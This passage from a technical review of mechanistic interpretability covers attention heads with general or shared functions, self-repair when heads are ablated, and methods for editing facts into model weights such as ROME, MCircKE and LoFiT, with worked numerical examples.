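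Earlier work had linked the other head to choosing answers in multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions, and its activations formed one continuous cloud. Across examples, it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. The features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content were nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they have examined only a few examples and cannot yet describe the function precisely enough to test it.

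Even a precise rule may cover only part of what a head does. A third head in Haiku attends to the item that doesn't belong. In 98 per cent of 185 sentences listing five cities as belonging to a country, the head attended more from the country's name to the one foreign city than to any of the others. But many of the head's examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit this rule.

### One function across several heads

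A function can also be spread across several heads, as in attention superposition, where a layer has more attention behaviours than heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for this by training a replacement for each attention layer. In Pythia-160M, each replacement has about 6,000 simple units instead of 12 heads, and 64 of them are active at each token. Each unit writes along a single direction.

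About a quarter of the learned units drew on several of the original heads. One unit, which continues repeated patterns ending in "you", came almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7. Yet Luger and colleagues say there is no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear across several, whereas heads 5.0 and 5.7 are each recognisable as induction heads. They also note that units limited to one output direction will split a broad function such as succession into many pieces, so we can't infer how many functions a head has from the number of units.

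Attention heads do interfere with one another in small artificial models. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a two-head model that solves its task perfectly, although what the model copies from one token depends on other tokens that the head isn't attending to.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of mixing in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. Head 1.1 looks like an ordinary previous token head, with about 60 per cent of its attention on the token before. But removing one piece of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head in that layer that had attended strongly to them.

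The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks. This interaction makes several heads, including 1.1, attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Removing head 1.1 would therefore remove only part of the previous-token behaviour, and part of this attention to boundaries as well.

### Separate representations, shared heads

In a real language model, nobody knows the full list of functions in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a confusing head has several functions, contributes to a larger one, or is the wrong unit to study. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML, 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences for which the required computation is known.

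*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes how five hidden processes generate such sequences. The processes run side by side, and each emits a symbol at every step. Three of them have three symbols and two have four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. The model sees each combination as a single arbitrary token, with no indication that it has parts.

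To predict the next token, the model has to track the state of each process, or factor. Tracking all the combinations jointly would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the factors are independent given the tokens seen so far, the model can track each one separately, using 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. Shai and colleagues found that the trained models used about ten dimensions and kept the factors in orthogonal subspaces.

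One might expect each factor to have its own heads as well, but the ICML paper shows that it need not. What matters for a factor is the total that all the heads write into its subspace. A simplified version of the paper's measure, effective subspace attention, makes this clear. If head $h$ pays attention $A^h_{ij}$ from position $i$ to position $j$ and writes into factor $f$'s subspace with strength $g_h^{(f)}$, the total is

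$$E^{(f)}_{ij} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, g_h^{(f)}$$

The invented example below has two factors, A and B, and two earlier tokens.

| Head | Attention to the nearer token | Attention to the farther token | Strength for A | Strength for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model, head 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Specialised model, head 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shared model, head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
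| Shared model, head 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In both models, factor A receives 1.05 from the nearer token and 0.45 from the farther one, while factor B receives 0.75 from each. The two models make the same predictions, but only the first has a head for each factor. In the second, neither head's attention pattern matches either factor's split between the two tokens.

In the trained transformers, some heads specialised in one factor, some handled a factor jointly with other heads, and some contributed to more than one factor. The arrangement depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. Because these are small artificial problems, the results show that shared heads are possible, but not how common they are in language models.

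### Changing a head or part of it

Removing head 1 from the specialised model in the table would disrupt factor A but not B. In the shared model, removing it would disrupt both. But because the factors have separate subspaces, one could remove only what head 1 writes for A without affecting B. Eliminating A's update entirely would also require removing what head 2 writes for A.

If a head has one general function, the effects of editing it are easier to predict, though not necessarily narrower. Reversing the output of head 10.7 should help GPT-2 small with IOI, because the head would then raise the score of "Mary". It should also make "All's fair in love and love" more likely, along with other repetitions the model already tends to produce. The size of the effect is harder to predict, partly because the other negative head may suppress the same words more strongly in response.

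For a head with several functions, such as Pythia's head 12.0, reversing the whole output to disrupt counting would probably disrupt acronyms too. A more selective edit acts on part of the output. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use singular value decomposition, which writes a head's combined value and output matrix as a sum:

$$W_V W_O = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each term reads along one direction, $u_k$, and writes along another, $v_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. Changing one $\sigma_k$ alters only that term. Ahmad and colleagues found that only a few of these directions in the name movers matter much for IOI. In a task about gendered pronouns, scaling certain directions shifted the model's predictions between "he" and "she".

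The decomposition always produces directions at right angles, whether or not the head's functions divide that way. A function may need many directions or share one with another function. Luger and colleagues propose testing their line-width head more directly by building three narrower heads, one for each behaviour, and checking that together they reproduce the original output. They have not yet done this, so it is unclear whether someone could remove the head's handling of years without affecting line breaks or long words.

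## Removing a head and watching others compensate

After researchers remove a head entirely, later components often make up part of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, makes deletion unreliable both for measuring what a head does and for getting rid of a behaviour.

### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to an answer's score while every other component keeps its usual output. Its total effect, which ablation measures, is how much the score changes when we alter the component and let everything downstream respond.

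In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that, for most layers and prompts they tested, the total effect of removing a component was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal also deprives later components of an input, which might be expected to make the total effect larger. The invented figures below show how removing a head that contributes 2 logits can lower the logit by only 0.5.

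| Contribution to the right word's logit | Intact model | Head H removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head H | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A later negative head | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| A later backup head | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| All other components | +10.7 | +10.7 | 0 |
| Change in final normalisation | | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | 12.0 | 11.5 | −0.5 |

Final normalisation is the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the model computes its logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

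$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.5 - (-2.0) = 1.5$$

If we ranked heads by the damage their removal causes, we would credit H with only a quarter of its contribution. The backup head would look almost irrelevant, even though the model relies on it once H is removed.

### The backup name movers

The IOI circuit's eight backup heads take over when the three name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues found that, in the intact model, four of the backup heads resemble name movers, two copy both names about equally, and the other two tend to copy "John", the wrong answer.

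*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers lowered the lead of "Mary" from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their usual outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response does support the answer. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

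The two negative heads also contribute to the repair by suppressing "Mary" less, because the name movers are no longer raising its score. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's direct contribution before and after the removal, and attributed 39 per cent of the total repair to these two heads.

When a name mover copies a name, its output makes the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, and both reversals raise the score of "Mary". But the backup heads don't seem to respond to the name's score itself. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary", most backup heads barely changed. Some other part of that output must be reducing their attention to the name.

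Rushing and Nanda speculate that a backup head may be an ordinary name mover that usually comes after other heads have copied the name. Backup heads do copy names in some ordinary text, and they start doing so on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, several heads can do the same task if it hasn't been done yet, and the earliest one usually does it. Rushing and Nanda also say that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be backed up in the same way.

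### Whole layers in a factual recall task

McGrath and colleagues studied larger removals in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output from other prompts, then measured how every later layer's direct effect changed.

In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while most others hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked answer, also compensated by lowering it less when the attention layer supporting that answer was removed. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits.

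Attention layers contributed more of the compensation after removals in early layers, while MLP blocks contributed almost all of it after a removal at layer 23 of 32. At that layer, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in compensation.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

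### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text from the Pile, its training data. They removed individual heads by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text, then recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. For many heads in the later layers, removal lowered this logit by less than the head's direct effect on it. The same happened in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama 7B. The rest of the model usually made up for only part of the lost effect.

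Compensation varies widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect on a token barely predicts how much removing the head hurts the model's prediction of that token. Sometimes the compensation exceeds the head's contribution, so the model predicts the token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubt that any simple rule or single mechanism explains all this.

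One mechanism requires no response from any other component. A head that supports the right answer tends to write in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it usually makes the stream shorter. Final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no components after it, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

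where $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes of the stream before and after the removal. Take a logit of 12, a direct effect of 2 and a ratio of 1.02. The first term is then +0.24 and the second −2.04, so removing the head costs 1.8 logits instead of 2.

In many layers, this rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100 per cent to get a usable average, so they treat the average as a rough indication.

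They also traced part of the MLP response to a few neurons that lowered the right word's score less after the removal than before. In Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10 per cent of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. An editor who also removed the compensating neurons found on one prompt might miss the ones that compensate on the next.

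### What the ablation itself adds

Some apparent self-repair may come from how researchers remove a component. Ablation can give later components a combination of inputs that no real text would produce and that they were not trained to handle. Setting the output of head 11.2 in Pythia-160M to zero shrank the residual stream on every selected token, while replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text did so on 91 per cent of them. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

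Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show more precisely how an ablation can miss its mark. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that the model must label. If a neuron takes the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing its value with $v$ delivers a "dose" of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner statement. Suppose the neuron's value is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting its value to zero on the true statement is a dose of −4, far past the value for "false". Doing the same on the false statement is a dose of +4, which exaggerates the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove.

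Doses between −1 and 1 stay between values that the neuron takes on real text, and later components still compensated within that range. For most of them, the contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the contribution at a dose of 0. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight, because it opposes the earlier signal and does so less as that signal weakens. Of 81 later neurons and other directions across four models, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers conclude that self-repair is a weakening of opposition that was already present. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test in GPT-2 small also fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

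This explains why gradual compensation can look like a backup switching on. The compensation is still real, because a counterweight restores part of the answer even though nothing in the model has detected damage. The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, so other mechanisms may operate elsewhere.

Final normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't conflict with the 30 per cent figure, because the measures differ and swapping a neuron's value for its partner's doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does. Gong and colleagues found that the IOI backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance when normalisation was held fixed, so the handover between heads is mostly separate from the rescaling.

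### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared self-repair on IOI across six Pythia models. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how much the right name's lead shrank. In a further run, they stopped selected backup heads and negative heads from responding.

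| Model | Direct contribution removed | Actual loss | Loss with responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models improved slightly, while more than half of the loss remained in the three largest. One reason is that negative heads have less effect in the larger models. They reduce the right name's lead by about 25 per cent of its final value in Pythia-410M but only about 5 per cent in Pythia-12B, so there is less suppression to release. Preventing the larger models' responses makes the damage considerably worse, which shows that they still compensate.

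These results cover only one task, and McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model on a different task. We can't safely assume that large models don't repair themselves, or that an edit tested on a small model will have the same effect on a large one.

Compensation also follows changes to the weights. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to four bits each, using a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54. Other components can therefore compensate for a lasting edit that weakens a head, as they can for a temporary ablation.

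### Recovering from damaged text

Language models can also cope with damage to their input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models give the right answer when words in the prompt are missing, replaced or misspelled. They tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained two small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences, using only uncorrupted sequences. The larger one still got half its answers right when 40 per cent of the numbers were corrupted.

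To see where the recovery happens, Garg and Beck copied activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. In the first layer of the larger of the small models, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an intact one. A few layers later, restoring intact positions had more effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from restoring the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

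Garg and Beck call this "related but distinct" from self-repair, and the distinction seems right. In self-repair the network has lost a part, whereas here the network is intact and the text is damaged. The model may therefore succeed because the remaining text is enough to work out the answer. For example, several surviving terms can reveal the rule of a number sequence.

In one experiment, Garg and Beck removed four, six or all eight heads in a single layer, and accuracy stayed close to normal on average. This could reflect self-repair, or the layer may not have been needed. They did not measure whether other heads changed their contributions, which would distinguish the two explanations.

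### Testing heads together

Because of self-repair, testing heads one at a time can understate the importance of both the main heads and their backups. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports that two of the IOI name movers, 9.9 and 10.0, show almost no effect when tested singly but contribute clearly when paired with other heads. Someone who chose which heads to edit by removing them one at a time could miss both.

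Testing every combination of heads is impossible, so Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them already gone, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This separated the known IOI backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. When they started from the wrong three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the method works only if someone has already identified the main heads. It was also much less accurate on other circuits. Across twelve further tests, its rankings had an average agreement of only 0.12 with the repair each head actually performed.

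A model may not always have a compact backup for a removed circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models, then repeated the search. The best replacement circuits had faithfulness near zero. A more diffuse backup could still exist, because the search was limited to small sets of connections.

Variation between inputs is probably the hardest problem in deleting a behaviour. Removing the name movers and all eight known backups might stop GPT-2 small from completing the original IOI sentences, but researchers found those backups using 15 sentence templates. In other text, different heads or neurons may compensate, and the behaviour could partly return. Anyone deleting the behaviour would need to search again for compensating components after the deletion, on prompts unlike those used to choose the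 heads.

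## Writing a new fact into the weights along a circuit

A lasting edit that replaces a stored fact should also update whatever follows from that fact. If an edit changes the name of the prime minister, the model should also give the right answer when asked which party the new prime minister leads. Replacing a fact looks easier than deleting a behaviour if we consider only the original question, because the model should still answer it and only the answer has to change.

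### One fact in one matrix

The best-known method of this kind is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the prompt normally and stored the activations, ran it again with random noise added to the token vectors of "Space Needle", and then repeated the noisy run with one stored activation put back.

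Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention heads in later layers carry them to the end of the prompt.

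ROME treats the second weight matrix of one such block, $W$, as a lookup table. The block's neuron activations form a key $k$, and the matrix returns a value $Wk$, which the block adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Record the subject's key, $k_*$, at its last token, averaged over 50 short random openings.
2. Search for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
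3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now returns $v_*$, with as little effect on other keys as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ measures how strongly the dimensions of the keys are active, alone and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one and changes every row of the matrix by a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify the edited layer.

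The formula also shows that the edit has side effects, because any other key receives the same change in output, scaled by how much it resembles $k_*$. In an invented example, keys have two dimensions, the Space Needle's key is (1, 1), and $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the first dimension is more active in ordinary text.

| Key | Share of the change if we ignore $C$ | Share of the change with $C$ |
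|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, (1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Common dimension only, (1, 0) | 50% | 20% |
| Rare dimension only, (0, 1) | 50% | 80% |

ROME limits changes along common directions by allowing larger changes along rare ones. If another subject's key is very similar to the Space Needle's, the edit will also partly shift the model's output for that subject toward Paris.

On a standard set of 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME produced the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer produced it 99.6 per cent of the time, so the main difficulty in editing is not getting the model to give the new answer.

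### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion parameters, completes correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, and separately edited it with ROME at nine different layers. Their main measure of success is how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability the edit achieves:

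$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to change by editing that layer, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

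These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 per cent presumably comes from failures at that last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noised subject, the same input that tracing uses.

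Their explanation is that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store it, and Makelov and colleagues' proof about patches and weight edits is consistent with this. On this view, tracing measures where the model carries a fact, which need not be where an edit works best. Tracing was still useful for choosing the token, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than elsewhere.

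Later work supports the idea that the best layer depends more on the model than on the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing every fact at one fixed layer. It used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, on three models. In GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 98.7 per cent on CounterFact, compared with 100 per cent for the individually chosen layers. On WikiBio, a set of longer biographical texts, it scored 82.6 per cent, compared with 89.0. The layer identified by causal tracing scored only 68.9 per cent.

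The fixed layer had an unfair advantage in this comparison, because the researchers found it by trying every layer on the test data. They also proposed a method that needs less compute and no trial edits. For each layer, it compares the gradient for the old answer with the gradient for the new one, then picks the layer where the two match most strongly. This raised the WikiBio score from 68.9 to 74.8 per cent.

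Tracing can work better for choosing one layer for a whole model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of edits was 0.98 in LLaDA. It was 0.33 in Dream, because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

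### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is how causal tracing locates facts. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, which favours those that extract an answer and format it. Many facts share these components. Editing them might change the model's answer to one kind of question but leave the old fact available for answering others.

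They looked instead for the MLP blocks that add the fact to the subject's representation. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they used path patching to find the components that write the answer directly, and then the MLP blocks that act through those components. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they fine-tuned only the chosen parts, with a penalty for changing other facts or ordinary text.

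The researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the same athletes. Models edited at the lookup blocks gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes to see whether they would recover the true sports of the other half. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the old knowledge after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup blocks. On CounterFact, the lookup edits also affected similar subjects slightly less.

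This is compatible with the result of Hase and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues agree that edits guided by tracing often do no better than updating the whole model. They add a different way of locating a fact and a harder test of whether it has changed. The advantage also depends on the edit. When they changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods did about equally well.

### The circuit after an edit

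An edit to one MLP block leaves the rest of the circuit unchanged, so the later heads must use whatever the block now writes. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-2's circuits before and after edits. One edit made "Intel" the answer to a question about the maker of a controller. Before the edit, mover head 15.3 attended to the word "controller" and copied it. After a ROME edit, the same head attended to the same place but wrote "Intel". The head's weights were unchanged, and it was still moving information from the subject, but ROME had changed that information.

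Fine-tuning produced the same answer more crudely. When the researchers fine-tuned the first MLP block, its output alone gave "Intel" a logit above 10, which dominated everything that followed. With both methods, the edited model also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server.

Questions that needed a further step went wrong in a similar way. Yao and colleagues edited a model to change the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked for the capital and the currency of his home country. The model had answered both correctly before the edit, but now answered "China" to both. A mover head that used to extract the final answer now extracted the new country, which the edit had made too prominent.

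These are individual cases, so they don't show how often each failure occurs. It is also unclear whether GPT-2 reasons through the steps at all. When the researchers deleted the words describing the first step, the unedited model still gave the final answer. It may therefore connect the person to the capital directly, in which case changing his country would not be enough to change the capital.

### Editing the path as well as the fact

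In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured this failure on 3,000 edits from MQuAKE, a test that pairs each changed fact with questions that need two to four steps. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL stated the new fact correctly 61.5 per cent of the time but answered only 12.5 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly.

They looked for the cause in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of 20 heads. A typical question was which language is associated with the company that made the game Crysis 2. To answer it, the model has to link the game to Crytek, the intermediate entity, and then Crytek to English. This two-step question involved components that a one-step question about Crytek did not, most of them in the middle and late layers, so an edit based on the one-step question would miss them.

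The researchers then tested each head on 100 such chains. They changed the subject of the prompt, restored one head's original output, and measured the share of the lost logit difference that this recovered, first for the intermediate entity and then for the final answer. Of the 720 heads, 54 recovered at least 1 per cent for one or the other.

| Main effect | Heads | Median layer |
|---|---|---|
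| Intermediate entity | 14 | 23 |
| Final answer | 9 | 31 |
| Both | 31 | – |

A head counts as serving one purpose if its effect for that purpose is more than twice its effect for the other. The difference in depth is consistent with the model working out the company before the language. But the researchers measured the effect on the intermediate entity with a separate prompt that requires only the company as its answer, so the 31 heads that serve both purposes might simply carry whatever answer a prompt calls for. The experiment doesn't show that the model works out "Crytek" as a step toward "English".

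Their editing method, MCircKE, changes the weights along the whole path:

1. Join the original facts into a multi-step question, and write a matching question about a different subject.
2. Score every edge between components with EAP-IG, the gradient method that Li and Subramani used, and keep the strongest few thousand.
3. Attach a low-rank adapter to each weight matrix that these edges involve, and freeze the rest of the model.
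4. Train the adapters on the new fact.

The edit changes matrices in attention heads as well as MLP blocks, each with a change of rank up to 32, whereas ROME makes a rank-one change to a single matrix. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about the new fact itself and to multi-step questions. CaKE, the strongest earlier method on the GPT models, trains the model on extra examples that use the new fact in multi-step questions.

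| Method | GPT-2 XL, fact | GPT-2 XL, multi-step | GPT-J, fact | GPT-J, multi-step | Qwen2.5 7B, fact | Qwen2.5 7B, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on the full model | 52.9 | 25.6 | 47.6 | 9.8 | 35.9 | 31.2 |
| ROME | 61.5 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 23.2 | 85.8 | 39.0 |
| CaKE | 76.7 | 40.5 | 85.3 | 56.3 | 84.5 | 35.4 |
| MCircKE | 73.9 | 49.0 | 85.2 | 59.3 | 87.9 | 46.2 |

MCircKE does best on multi-step questions in all three models, and its lead over the next best method ranges from 3 points in GPT-J to over 8 in GPT-2 XL. It still fails on more than half of these questions in GPT-2 XL and Qwen.

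Results from 1,000 edits to GPT-2 Large suggest that the circuit itself matters. Training along the circuit gave 67.7 per cent accuracy on multi-step questions, compared with 39.3 for training everything, 26.0 for training the MLP blocks alone and 15.1 for training the same number of random edges. Training the MLP blocks alone gave 58.9 per cent on the new fact itself, which suggests that they can store the fact but that using it takes changes elsewhere. Similarly, with small circuits of 100 to 300 edges, the model stated the new fact about 62 per cent of the time but answered only about a quarter of the four-step questions correctly. Performance levelled off at around 2,000 edges.

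The search begins with a multi-step question, so an editor would need to anticipate which kinds of conclusion the new fact should support. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether an edit made along one chain of facts also helps with chains the search didn't include.

### Small offsets on selected heads

The same question of whether location matters arises when the aim is to improve a whole task instead of one fact. In *LoFiT* (2024), Yin, Ye and Durrett trained a small offset vector for each of a few attention heads. The method first trains a set of scaling factors for every head on a few hundred examples, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. It selects the 3 to 10 per cent of heads whose factors grew most, discards the factors, and trains one vector per selected head:

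$$z \leftarrow z + v$$

The original weights don't change, but the model adds $v$ to the head's output $z$ at every token of every prompt. The offsets are therefore new permanent parameters, though they act like steering vectors.

To see whether the choice of heads matters, the researchers trained offsets for one task on the heads selected for another. The tasks were TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; a version of MQuAKE that states the changed fact in the prompt; and CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships in a story. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 7B with 32 heads.

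| Source of the heads | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.1 | 72.7 | 85.1 |
| MQuAKE | 45.8 | 73.4 | 89.6 |
| CLUTRR | 47.1 | 71.3 | 89.6 |
| Random choice | 46.6 | 71.9 | 88.0 |

On TruthfulQA, the heads selected for the task gave an advantage of at least 11 points, and heads selected for the other tasks were no better than random ones. On MQuAKE the advantage was small, and on CLUTRR the heads selected for MQuAKE did as well as CLUTRR's own. The sets selected for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads.

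This seems to conflict with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of whole components are barely specific to their tasks. But most of the components shared by all their tasks were MLP blocks, which LoFiT doesn't change. The experiments also differ in that removing a head tests whether the model depends on it, while training an offset tests whether adding to the head's output helps. A head that many tasks need could still be a particularly good place to improve performance on one of them.

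*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) presents a more direct challenge, also using TruthfulQA. It builds on an earlier method that picks 16 of a model's 1,024 heads because a classifier can read truthfulness from their outputs, then shifts those outputs in a truthful direction. With simple shifts, the 16 chosen heads clearly beat random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random sets of 16 often did as well as the chosen heads, and about as well as training all the heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five were each as effective as training the whole model, and none of the five stood out in the classifier test.

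The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Wang and Veitch judged the model's written answers. When they scored it on multiple-choice questions, as LoFiT's comparison does on TruthfulQA, the chosen heads had a slight advantage. Unlike LoFiT, they also let the strength of each edit vary with the input. A sufficiently flexible edit may work almost anywhere, so its success is weak evidence that the edited heads normally produce the behavior. Random edges gave poor results in MCircKE, however, so the choice of location matters for at least some tasks and training methods.

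### Damage to unrelated knowledge

The usual measure of side effects is locality, the extent to which an edit leaves answers to unrelated questions unchanged. The score depends heavily on which questions are used. Datta and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at the layer recommended by causal tracing and measured a locality of 0.96 out of 1 on a set of short factual questions. The same method in the same model scored 0.29 on WikiBio. R-ROME raised this to 0.57, so part of the damage came from how ROME calculates its update.

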